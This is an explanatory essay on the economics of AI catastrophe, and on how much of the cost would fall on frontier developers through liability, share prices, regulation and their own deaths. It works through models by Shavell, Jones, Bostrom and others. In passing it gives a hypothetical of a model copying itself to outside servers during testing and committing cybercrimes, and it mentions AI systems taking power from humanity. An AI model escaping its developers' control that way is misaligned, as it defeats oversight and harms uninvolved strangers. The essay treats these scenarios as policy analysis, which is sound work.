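# How much of the cost of an AI catastrophe falls on the company that causes it

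## What it means for a developer to bear the cost of a catastrophe

Frontier developers are the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many researchers think these models could cause a catastrophe or help someone else cause one, for instance by attacking infrastructure or making a biological weapon. Most of the victims would have no connection with the company. Economists and lawyers therefore ask how much of the cost would fall on the company and the people who run it, since people usually take more care over losses they expect to bear themselves.

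Suppose criminals use a developer's model to shut down power grids and payment systems in several countries, causing $5 trillion in damage. Households and businesses lose most of it. Insurers cover some of their losses, and governments pay for part of the repairs. The victims sue the developer, and if they win, it pays until its money runs out. Nobody at the company has to pay the rest of the $5 trillion, but its shares fall, perhaps to nothing. The chief executive loses a job, a reputation and a fortune held in shares, and an engineer loses a salary and some stock options.

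### Externalities and the internalized share

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than those who decide on it. The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote in 1920 of "incidental disservices" to third parties who cannot easily get compensation. One of his examples, quoted in *Social Externalities and Economic Analysis* (Fleurbaey, Kanbur and Viney, 2020), is a landowner who preserves game and whose rabbits overrun the neighbour's land. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil applies the idea to AI catastrophes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Developers create catastrophic risks that they do not bear, which Weil calls the core policy problem of frontier AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists catastrophic risk among AI's externalities, along with lost jobs and higher electricity bills near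 data centers.

Harm to a company's own customers is a partial exception. When a car's brakes fail, the driver and a pedestrian may both get hurt. The driver would have paid less for a car with a known brake fault, so the manufacturer bears some of the driver's harm through its sales, but the pedestrian never bought anything. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes this point with a Volkswagen recall, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies it to frontier AI. If a coding agent puts a bug into a client's platform and the platform goes down, the developer has an angry customer. If a model copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits cybercrimes, the victims are strangers, and the company faces much less market pressure. The $5 trillion attack mostly harms people who aren't the developer's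 customers.

The internalized share measures how much of the cost comes home:

> internalized share = the decision-maker's own expected loss ÷ everyone's expected loss

An injurer's share of the cost of an accident is the loss he expects to bear divided by the total expected loss, where an expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. When only one size of accident is possible, the probability cancels, so his share is the amount he would pay divided by the total loss. The economist Steven Shavell gives the standard example of an injurer who has $30,000 and would owe $100,000 after an accident. This injurer is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages. Shavell points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that he will treat the accident exactly as if it cost $30,000, which makes his share 30 percent.

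When accidents vary in size, the man's overall share of the expected cost depends on how likely each accident is. If he has a 10 percent chance of causing a $10,000 accident and a 1 percent chance of causing the $100,000 one, the total expected loss is $1,000 for each, or $2,000 in all. His own expected loss is $1,000 for the small accident and $300 for the large one, so his share is 65 percent. That figure averages the 100 percent he bears of the small accident and the 30 percent he bears of the large one. Any single percentage for an AI company is similarly hard to interpret unless one knows which catastrophes it includes.

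### Who "the developer" is

The formula needs a decision-maker, and "the developer" is really four parties with different things to lose.

The company is a legal person that owns the computers and the cash and buys the insurance. A court can order it to pay, and it can go bankrupt, but it can't be killed in a catastrophe as people can.

The company's shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose only what they invested. If the company owes $5 trillion and has only a fraction of it, the victims cannot claim the shareholders' houses or savings to cover the rest.

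A developer's leaders decide what to train and when to release it. They usually hold shares, so they lose money as other shareholders do, but they also risk their careers and reputations, and they can gain power or fame that ordinary investors don't. The staff build and test the models. They have salaries and often some equity, and they can refuse work or quit. Both leaders and staff can also die in a catastrophe.

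These losses overlap. If the company pays $1 billion in damages, its shareholders lose roughly that same $1 billion, including the loss on the chief executive's own stake. Adding up the four columns would therefore count some dollars two or three times. For predicting behavior, the total matters less than the losses of whoever makes the decision. In most companies that means the leaders, who are under pressure from investors and staff.

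### Three sizes of catastrophe

How much each party loses depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe is. Harm within assets is damage the responsible company could pay for in full. Harm beyond assets is damage larger than the company could pay for, but courts and markets still work. Extinction-level harm is the death of everyone.

Costs can reach a developer's people through six channels, and few of them work at all three sizes.

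| Channel | Harm within assets | Harm beyond assets | Extinction-level harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Company can pay in full | Company pays until it is bankrupt | Nobody left to sue |
| Share price | Falls with damages and lost sales | Falls to zero at worst | No market |
| Regulation | Fines, stricter rules | Closure, bans, prosecutions | Only rules already in force |
| Reputation | Lost customers and recruits | Follows leaders and staff after the company is gone | None |
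| One's own death | Unlikely | Possible | Certain |
| Concern for others | Works | Works | Works, beforehand |

Even in the first column, which is the optimistic one, a company that could pay will do so only if a court finds it liable. That is easier to establish under strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm it caused whether or not it was careless, than under a rule that requires proof of negligence. The boundary also depends on the company's wealth. Trout counts any accident above $100 million as catastrophic, but a rich developer could pay for one several times that size.

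Once damages have bankrupted a company, its financial penalty stops growing with the harm. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage, because it can never lose more than $100 million. Askell and her coauthors expect AI companies to give such extreme risks too little weight for the same reason. The prospect of a government rescue, which Trout lists among the distortions that insurance might correct, would reduce the expected penalty further. Regulation and reputation remain more effective because they can reach individuals, such as a chief executive who can still face prosecution and lose friends after the company collapses.

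Weil groups the second and third sizes together as "uninsurable" risks, since a damages award is worthless both when the company is bankrupt and when the legal system has stopped functioning. They differ in how they affect deterrence, because the leaders of a bankrupt company are still alive and may be well off, while an extinction would kill them too. (A disaster that killed a billion people and brought down the courts would fit neither class well.) At the extreme, only fear for one's own life, concern for others and rules that governments have already put in place can restrain a developer.

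Concern for others is hard to classify. Fleurbaey, Kanbur and Viney propose to speak of an externality only where no economic, social or psychological mechanism aligns private and social interests, and they count altruism and moral norms, like prices, among these mechanisms. By that standard, a chief executive who cared about every stranger as much as about himself would create no externality, even though the strangers would still bear the loss. It seems better to leave concern for others out of the internalized share and treat it as a separate restraint, so that readers can see how much depends on the character of a few people. That restraint may be considerable. Askell and her coauthors, all at OpenAI when they wrote, find it implausible that profit alone drives AI companies, and they warn that treating companies as if it did can become self-fulfilling.

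### Putting deaths on the same scale

The costs so far have all been in dollars, but a catastrophe may also kill people, and the total used to calculate the developer's share has to include those deaths. To convert deaths into dollars, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 1,000 people will each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

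American policy uses about that figure. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) starts from $9.1 million for 2012, which adjustments for prices and incomes have raised to $14.2 million for 2025. The economist Charles Jones uses roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025) that this is more than a year of American output per person.

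The method is less reliable when applied to a whole catastrophe. It is based on how people value small risks, and someone who would accept a 1-in-1,000 risk of death for $10,000 would not accept certain death for $10 million. It also depends on income. People in poor countries have less money to give up for safety, so a local figure would be lower there, and using the American figure for everybody is a moral decision more than a measurement. Multiplying that figure by eight billion people gives a sum far larger than all the wealth in the world, which nobody could pay and no court could award. The sum is still useful for comparing losses, but not for estimating what a developer would pay.

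The loss of people not yet born is harder to value. Nobody can observe their willingness to pay, and, as the economist and politician Andrew Leigh points out in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. Whether their absence is a loss depends on one's ethics. On what philosophers call the total view, extinction destroys the value of every worthwhile life that would have followed, while on a person-affecting view, people who never exist have lost nothing. The discount rate matters about as much. At 5 percent a year, one life today outweighs eight billion lives five hundred years from now, which Leigh thinks most people would reject. Jones avoids the dispute by giving future generations no value, and still finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios.

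### A small share and a weak deterrent are different things

Counting losses to future people makes the total cost of a catastrophe enormous and the developer's share of it tiny. But the developer's own losses stay the same, so counting future people gives a self-interested developer no reason to behave differently. The fact that developers bear a tiny share of the cost therefore doesn't show that they have little reason to be careful.

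In Shavell's model, an injurer spends *x* on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident given that care, *h* is the harm, and *y* is the injurer's assets, which are smaller than *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, but an injurer who is strictly liable and indifferent to risk minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. Because *h* does not appear in the second expression, doubling the harm halves the share the injurer pays without changing how much care he takes. His care depends instead on *y*. He takes none if his assets are low enough, and more as they grow.

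In a hypothetical case, Weil supposes that an AI system has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. If the developer has $100 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $200 million, or 10 percent of the total. It would spend $50 million on a precaution that removes the risk, but it would not spend $500 million, even though society as a whole would be $1.5 billion better off. A 10 percent share is therefore enough to motivate cheap precautions but not expensive ones, and holding back a product while rivals release theirs can be very expensive.

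A small share of a total loss can still be a large loss to the person who bears it, and death is the most extreme case. William Forster Lloyd, a nineteenth-century economist whom Fleurbaey and his coauthors also quote, imagined two men with a common purse. Each spends a guinea as carelessly as he would spend half a guinea of his own, and with many partners the motive for thrift disappears. This reasoning depends on the partners dividing the loss, which they can't do with death. A chief executive who dies in an extinction loses his whole life, even though it is only about one eight-billionth of the lives lost.

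A developer may also go ahead even if a catastrophe would cause it a large loss. If a rival will run the same risk anyway, the developer faces the same expected loss from a catastrophe whether it goes ahead or waits, so that loss doesn't affect its choice. For this reason, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race in the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do). Above a certain market size, those firms race even though success has a negative expected value for them. Both results depend on the models' assumptions, but they show that a developer with a lot to lose will not necessarily hold back.

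There are four competing views of how this applies to real developers. Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that developers bear almost none of the cost, because nearly all of it falls on other people. Matthew Barnett, in a 2025 comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, argues that developers do have strong reasons to be careful, since extinction would kill them and wipe out their equity along with everything else. A third view is that each developer counts only the risk it adds beyond what its rivals would create anyway. Weil argues that liability law, with some changes to the rules on damages, can make developers pay for the risks they create.

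## The view that developers bear almost none of the cost

Katja Grace and others who hold this view argue that a company can lose only what it has, which in a large enough catastrophe is very little compared with what everybody else loses. They don't claim that developers are reckless or indifferent to humanity. One argument for the view concerns extinction, where the company is a tiny part of what is lost. Another concerns disasters that most people survive, where the company's penalty stops growing once it is bankrupt.

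### A company compared with the world

Anthropic's market value was roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. At the American figure of $10 million per statistical life, the lives of the world's 8.2 billion people are worth $82 quadrillion. If extinction destroyed both, the shareholders' financial loss would be about 0.002 percent of the total. At $1 million per life, which allows for lower incomes elsewhere, the total would be $8.2 quadrillion and the shareholders' loss would be 0.02 percent of it.

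The company's share stays small even if a life is valued lower still. Alvarez and colleagues, whose model of COVID-19 lockdowns appears in *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic*, valued a life at 20 years of GDP per head. World output per person is around $14,000 a year, so a life would be worth $280,000 and the company's share would be about 0.08 percent. Even that overstates the share, because their figure was for people with about ten years left to live, and extinction would also kill children.

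Counting the lives of the company's own people barely changes its share of the cost. If 10,000 owners and employees die, valued at $10 million each, the loss on the company's side grows from $1.75 trillion to $1.85 trillion. Barnett would reply that each of them minds dying very much, whatever fraction of humanity they make up. Leigh notes in his Australian Treasury lecture that future people could number in the trillions. Counting one trillion of them at the same value as people alive today would make the company's share more than 100 times smaller.

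This arithmetic doesn't predict what a developer will do. Grace, writing at AI Impacts, tries to fill that gap by asking when an ordinary person, who may strongly want humanity to survive, would still take an action that endangers it. She gives three conditions. Extinction must be either uncertain or far enough away that the person can enjoy the benefits first. The person must not care about humanity's survival radically more than about everything else in their life. And they must gain something from the action.

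Her everyday example is a client who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The client thinks that systems like this AI lawyer are gradually taking power and resources away from humanity, and regrets it. But hiring the AI lawyer for one more case makes almost no difference to the outcome, so the client isn't willing to pay thousands of dollars more to avoid it.

Another of her examples is closer to a frontier developer. Somebody has to choose between deploying the largest model yet built and trying to call off the project. They believe that models become a threat to humanity at some scale, and they think there is a 1 percent chance that this one is past that scale. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their own career, so a 1 percent chance of losing it matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career. They will therefore deploy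 if calling off the project would set their career back by a tenth or more. To sacrifice their whole career over a 1 percent risk, they would need to value humanity's future at least 100 times as much as their career.

The example works because the risk is small. At a 50 percent risk, the same person would be gambling with the equivalent of five careers and ought to stop. Grace also expects that in many scenarios the disaster would come decades after the decisions that caused it. A sixty-year-old who expects it in forty years has little of their own life at stake, while someone who expects it in three years has nearly all of their remaining life at stake. Her conclusion allows for this, since she claims only that knowing about the danger is unlikely to reliably remove the incentive to deploy. She adds that the incentive to hold back is even weaker when other people would deploy the system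 anyway.

### Launching too early

Participants in older online debates about AI risk made a related argument about timing. Suppose the benefit of launching an artificial general intelligence grows over time, while the risk falls as researchers learn to control it. At some point the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost, and somebody launches. That point comes sooner for a private company than for the world as a whole, because the company ignores most of the cost.

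Suppose a successful launch would earn the company $1 trillion and be worth $100 trillion to the world, while a failed launch would cost the company $1.75 trillion and the world $82 quadrillion. On average, the company would gain from launching once the chance of failure fell below 36 percent, but the world would gain only once it fell below 0.12 percent. If safety research halved the risk every year, the company would launch about eight years too early.

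In this example the company launches early because it gets 1 percent of the benefits but bears only 0.002 percent of the cost. A company that also got 0.002 percent of the benefits would wait exactly as long as the world would want it to. A small share of the cost is therefore dangerous only when the developer's share of the benefits is larger, which is almost certainly true of a profitable company. The example also counts only the company's money and leaves out the lives of its leaders, who would probably not accept a 36 percent chance of their own deaths.

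*When is AI safety research harmful* applies this reasoning to safety research. If the people deciding on a launch accept far more risk than they should, safety research may do harm by lowering the risk to a level they will accept. In the example above, research that cut the chance of failure from 50 percent to 30 percent would lead the company to launch at roughly 250 times the risk the world should tolerate.

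### Damages stop growing at bankruptcy

The argument from bankruptcy applies even if no one dies. It rests on Shavell's model, in which an injurer takes potential losses into account only up to the value of his assets. If he is strictly liable and risk-neutral, he takes as much care as society would want when the potential harm is below that limit, but harm beyond it doesn't make him more careful. A company with $1 trillion to lose would take the same care against a $2 trillion disaster as against an equally likely and equally preventable one that was a hundred times worse.

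According to Shavell, an injurer in this position may take too little care, and may also engage in an activity he should have avoided altogether. Suppose an $800 billion company could earn $20 billion by releasing a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. Its own expected loss is $8 billion, so it goes ahead, even though the expected damage of $50 billion exceeds the $20 billion it would earn.

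The same cap weakens the motive to buy insurance. If Shavell's injurer has $30,000 and faces a possible $100,000 judgment, 70 percent of his premium for full cover would go toward damage he would never have had to pay for himself. For an $800 billion company facing a $5 trillion claim, the share is 84 percent. In the model, a risk-neutral injurer buys no insurance, and a risk-averse one buys none unless his assets reach a critical level.

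How much the cap matters depends on how much the disaster costs. Articles in Lawfare and on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argue that frontier AI companies underinvest in safety partly because they would be judgment-proof, and both use past disasters to convey the scale. Hurricane Katrina cost about $125 billion, and COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. The table compares these sums with the $1.75 trillion that Anthropic's shareholders could have lost after its first day of trading if a court had held the company fully liable.

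| Disaster | Total cost | Largest share the shareholders could bear |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 100% |
| Cyberattack on several countries | $5 trillion | 35% |
| COVID-19, United States only | $16 trillion | 11% |
| Extinction, at $10 million per life | $82 quadrillion | 0.002% |

"Almost none" is a fair description of the last row but not of the first two. The view is strongest for the worst catastrophes, which are the ones its supporters worry about most.

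### A $5 trillion attack on an $800 billion company

The $5 trillion cyberattack is a hypothetical from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who is not an obvious advocate of heavy regulation. In *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026), he discusses a voluntary framework that he and Kevin Frazier have proposed for testing models. In his scenario, Anthropic, which he valued at $800 billion in the spring of 2026, releases a model that somebody uses for the attack, and the lawsuits would bankrupt the company several times over. Ball concludes that a company has "little incentive" to prevent such harms if doing so is costly today.

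Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes Ball's example and agrees with most of it, but thinks "little" can be made more precise. He gives the attack a 1 in 10,000 chance, which makes society's expected loss $500 million. He assumes that the company disregards damages above $400 billion, so its own expected loss is $40 million, or 8 percent of society's.

Baker then asks how much each would spend on safety. The first precautions usually do the most good, so he assumes that equal amounts of money reduce the risk by equal proportions. His results fit a price of $20 million for every tenfold reduction. After spending *s*, the remaining risk is

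> *p*(*s*) = 1/10,000 × 10^(−*s* / $20 million)

Spending more is worthwhile until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. With this formula, that point comes when the expected loss falls to $8.7 million, which is $20 million divided by the natural logarithm of 10. The company starts from an expected loss of $40 million, so it would spend $13.3 million, while the best amount for society, which starts from $500 million, is $35.2 million.

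A company that bears 8 percent of the loss spends 38 percent of what it would if it bore all of it, but the remaining risk is more than 12 times as high, at 1 in 46,000 instead of 1 in 576,000. Baker puts the remaining risk to society at $122 million. The expected damage is $109 million, and his figure seems to include the $13.3 million that the company spent.

The $400 billion cap looks like a mistake, because shareholders of a ruined company lose its entire $800 billion market value, including goodwill, and their loss is what should influence the company's decisions. Baker chose the cap because much of an AI company's value is goodwill, which would vanish in a crisis, so a judgment for half its market value would be enough to ruin it. That may well be the right limit on how much the victims could collect. Using the shareholders' full loss instead raises the company's expected loss to $80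 million and its safety spending to $19.3 million, or 55 percent of the socially optimal amount.

The correction also affects what Baker's model implies for policy. Baker considers the possibility that safety spending forced on a company by regulators is only half as effective as spending it chooses for itself. The cost to society is the money spent on safety plus the expected damage that remains. With Baker's cap, leaving the company alone costs $122 million, while requiring the ideal amount of safety spending costs $76 million, even if all of that spending is half as effective. With the full $800 billion at stake, leaving the company alone costs $74 million, slightly less than the $76 million under regulation. But if only the extra spending is less effective and the company still spends its first $19.3 million well, regulation costs $56 million and is again the better option.

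A more important assumption is that safety is cheap. Baker chose his numbers for illustration, and nobody knows what a tenfold reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe would cost. If it cost $200 million instead of $20 million, the company's first dollar of spending would save it only 92 cents, even with $800 billion to lose. The company would therefore spend nothing, though the best amount for society would still be $152 million. Postponing a flagship model for several months would probably cost billions, and Ball's "little incentive" seems about right for precautions like that.

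### When the company must have been careless

These calculations assume strict liability. Under a negligence rule, the company would pay only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that a judgment-proof injurer has a stronger incentive to be careful under negligence, because taking enough care frees him from liability entirely, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely.

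Suppose, using Baker's numbers, that courts require $35.2 million of safety spending and can tell whether a company has done it. A company with $800 billion to lose can spend the full $35.2 million and be safe from lawsuits, or spend $19.3 million and accept an expected loss of $8.7 million. The second option is cheaper, at $28 million in total, so the company spends less than courts require. That option becomes more expensive as the company gets richer. At about $1.84 trillion, a little more than Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, full care becomes cheaper, although the company could still pay for barely a third of the damage. Under strict liability, the same company would spend only $26.5 million.

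Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, calls for strict liability because a single failure could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. But in Shavell's model, damage that exceeds the injurer's assets makes strict liability a weaker incentive for care than negligence.

Under a negligence rule, however, a careful company pays nothing after a disaster, so it has no financial reason to avoid projects that are too dangerous even when done carefully. Shavell treats care as effort that doesn't reduce the injurer's wealth. Most of a developer's precautions cost money, so paying for them leaves it with a little less to lose in a lawsuit, though Shavell thought this effect unimportant.

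The legal scholar Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence for foundation models (large models that other companies adapt to many uses), partly because it takes better account of the benefits that risky activities bring to outsiders. This reasonably complicates the view that developers ignore most of the cost, because much of the good their models do also goes to others. A company that had to pay for all the harm but received only some of the benefit could be too cautious.

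### Rare disasters and predictable deaths

Bankruptcy also leaves people less protected from rare disasters than from steady dangers that kill just as many on average. Marc Lipsitch, Nicholas Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued this in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (2016). They call lives predictable when one can forecast the number of deaths fairly accurately, as with road accidents in a large country, and unpredictable when a decision will most likely harm nobody but has a small chance of harming many.

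Suppose two companies each have $1 billion in assets. One sells a product that kills ten people every year. The other runs a laboratory with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting an epidemic that kills 100,000. Both kill ten people a year on average. At $10 million per death, the manufacturer owes $100 million every year and has a strong reason to fix the product. The laboratory would owe $1 trillion after an epidemic but can lose only its $1 billion, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year, and its financial incentive to save lives is a thousand times weaker than the manufacturer's.

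Lipsitch and his coauthors also blame the difficulty of estimating small probabilities, which common methods tend to underestimate. Experience is a poor guide to such risks. A laboratory with a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of causing an epidemic has a 99.9 percent chance of going ten years without one, and its managers may take this as proof that it is safe. A developer can make the same error after releasing dozens of models without a catastrophe.

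Underestimating the risk makes the effect of the cap worse. In Baker's example, a company with $800 billion to lose might believe the chance of the attack was 1 in 100,000 when it was really 1 in 10,000. It would then put its expected loss at $8 million, just under the $8.7 million at which safety spending starts to pay for itself, and would spend nothing.

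## The view that builders are deterred because they would die too

Bankruptcy limits what a company can lose, but a catastrophe could also kill its chief executive. Matthew Barnett based an argument on this in May 2025, in a comment on *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, an essay by Nate Sharpe. The essay describes a coordination problem in which everyone might privately think that racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) is madness, but nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead. Barnett denied that AI companies face this problem.

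Barnett's first reason is that an AI system that destroys the world would also kill the company's investors, as well as its founders and employees, who live in the "blast radius" like everyone else. A factory that dumps its waste into a river, by contrast, can leave the people downstream to deal with it. He also expects the main benefits of AI, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, to reach people everywhere and not just the company that builds the technology first. Finally, a catastrophe would wipe out the billions of dollars in equity that the companies hold. Barnett concludes that each company's private calculation "already contains a big slice of the social calculus."

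Barnett attributes the companies' apparent race to disagreement about the facts and about what matters. One company may think the danger rises slowly as AI improves, or may put a high value on economic growth, and it moves fast because it considers the risk worth taking. In a tragedy of the commons, by contrast, everyone would prefer that all hold back, but each gains by cheating. If Barnett is right, better evidence about the risk should slow developers more than a treaty would.

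Carl Shulman objected that each company counts only the risk it adds to what its rivals create. Barnett agreed that competition makes companies take more risk than they otherwise would, but he doubted that the best pace for society was much slower than the actual one. He also proposed checking whether the companies lobby for everyone to slow down. By September 2026, AI leaders were urging such a slowdown, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

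### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Barnett relies on a model that Charles Jones published in a journal in 2024. In the working-paper version, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much danger of extinction a society should accept in return for much faster growth. In the simplest case, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year, but every year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. A social planner, meaning an imaginary ruler who wants the best outcome for the whole population, decides how long to keep going. The planner should stop when

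> value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ annual extinction risk

A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or roughly six times the $40,000 they consume in a year. The right-hand side is 10, so the planner should run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Under log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The ratio then rises from 6 to 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. By then, there is a 33 percent chance that AI has killed everyone.

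Jones gets a much more cautious answer when the value of extra consumption falls faster as consumption rises. With a coefficient of risk aversion of 2 (log utility has a coefficient of 1), the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total extinction risk of 4 percent. The result is also very sensitive to the annual extinction risk. If that risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the right-hand side is only 5, and the planner would never start, even under log utility.

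In a second version of the model, AI permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 percent, and all of the extinction risk comes on the day it is launched. Jones also considers an AI that cures enough diseases to halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest one-time extinction risk the planner would accept.

| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
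|---|---|---|
| About 1 (log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2, well-being has an upper limit. If a year of life today is worth 6 units, a year with unlimited wealth is worth 7. Even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent.

The value of longer lives doesn't have that ceiling, because each extra year is worth about as much as each year a person already expects to live. With Jones's discounting of the future, halving the death rate is like raising each person's remaining life from 50 years to 67. Those 17 years would justify a 25 percent risk of losing all 67, even without extra growth. More concern for future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings unlimited wealth, a lower discount rate cuts that risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when lives stay the same length, but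 raises it from 30 to 91 percent when AI also halves the death rate, because later generations would live longer too.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so that people could expect to live another 1,400 years instead of 40. Launching it would then lengthen the average life of people now alive as long as the chance of extinction was below 97 percent. This is his simplest case, in which the only choice is to launch now or never. When he lets safety improve with time, the best choice in his models is often to wait, typically for months or a few years.

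In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these odds. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would take a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. If he is right about people's preferences, the models greatly overstate the risk society would choose to run, whatever they imply about developers.

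### Why a tiny share can be enough

Population size makes no difference in Jones's first model. Eight billion people lose far more in an extinction than one person does, but they also gain far more from growth, and the two effects cancel.

The same cancellation works for any gamble of this kind. Let *b* be what a person gains if the AI works, *c* what the person loses if it causes a catastrophe, and *p* the probability of the catastrophe, with both *b* and *c* measured against not building it. Going ahead is worthwhile for that person if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

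> (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c*, or equivalently *p* < *b* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

Multiplying *b* and *c* by the same number does not change the result, so the company in the earlier launch example would wait long enough if its share of the benefits were as small as its share of the cost. A leader who bears one eight-billionth of the cost and receives one eight-billionth of the benefit will accept the same risk that humanity as a whole should accept.

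Suppose that each person gains 1 unit if AI succeeds and loses 4 if it kills them. Everyone should then accept a risk of up to 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 percent. Suppose also that success would bring the leader of the company that builds it 3 more units, from profit, power or fame. The leader would lose the same 4 units as anyone else by dying but would gain 4 from success, and so would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. At a 35 percent risk, launching would bring the leader an average gain of 1.2 units, while everyone else would lose an average of 0.75.

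A leader's private gain matters less when everybody else also stands to gain a lot. In Bostrom's simplest case, the ordinary person gains 1,360 years of life and risks 40, and so would accept a risk of up to 97.1 percent. A leader whose private gain was worth another 40 years would accept 97.2 percent, so their interests barely conflict. Barnett's view thus works best for an AI that would transform everyone's life, and worst for an ordinary product release that brings most people a small benefit and the company a large one. But even in the best case, leaders and the public agree because both would accept almost any risk, so the leaders' fear of death wouldn't hold them back much.

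A private gain can even make a leader value safety more. In the example, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05 units to an ordinary person and 0.08 to the leader, who stands to gain more if things go well. The leader should therefore welcome any precaution that doesn't endanger the private gain.

Delay often endangers the private prize. Suppose that waiting a year would cut the risk from 15 to 10 percent. If waiting had no other effect, an ordinary person would gain 0.25 units from it and the leader would gain 0.4. But if there is a one-in-five chance that a rival with an equally safe system takes the private prize in the meantime, the leader's expected gain is 2.8 units from launching now and 2.66 from waiting, so the leader launches now.

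### Whether builders face the same odds as everyone else

Jones's model can't show whether the builders' ratio matches society's, because he assumes that everyone gains and loses alike. He also has a planner make the decision, rather than the companies. His own view of the companies is close to the opposite of Barnett's. Two months before Barnett's comment, Jones wrote that there are "clearly huge externalities" to what AI labs do, and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He told Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school, that the labs are in a "classic prisoner's dilemma," since each expects the race to go on without it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that the labs "do not internalize the risks to all of us."

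Barnett is right only if the leaders' private gains are small compared with the value of their own lives and of the benefits they share with everyone. He argues that most senior executives want market share and profits, and that few seek dominance that would justify a much higher chance of dying. That may be true, but ordinary profit is a private gain too. If a leader values their own life at $1 billion, a hundred times the usual American figure, a 0.1 percent risk of extinction costs them an expected $1 million, and a $2 million bonus would more than make up for it. At $10 million per life, the same risk costs the world's population an expected $82 trillion.

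The wish to survive justifies far more safety spending when many people share the cost. In his paper on safety spending, Jones finds that in his baseline case even a completely selfish population should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for a decade to cut the extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. That reduction is worth about $33,000 to someone whose life is worth $10 million. Hundreds of millions of people have reason to pay for it jointly, but no executive would fund it alone out of a wish to survive.

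The leaders would also need to have roughly the public's attitude to risk, and Jones suspects that they don't. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford economic policy institute SIEPR, he says that entrepreneurs who are very tolerant of risk may be more willing to take these gambles than the average person. In his own model, where neither has any private gain, a founder with log utility would accept a 35 percent chance of extinction for faster growth, while a citizen with a risk aversion of 2 would accept 4.9 percent. Barnett could fairly call this a disagreement about values, but the founder would be making the decision for the citizen too.

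The richer people are, the less they need extra consumption and the more they have to lose by dying. At a risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula implies that the average American should accept an extinction risk of up to 1.7 percent for a year of 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes ten times as much should accept only up to 0.14 percent, and someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4 percent. Rich founders should therefore be more cautious than the public, unless they want something from AI that they can't already buy, such as fame, influence or a much longer life.

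Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have more reason to want superintelligence soon. If AI added 20 years to every life, a person with 15 years left would gain on average as long as the risk of being killed by it was below 57 percent. For a person with 60 years left, the limit would be 25 percent. An elderly founder and a young engineer at the same company could therefore disagree about how much risk to accept, even if both thought only of their own survival.

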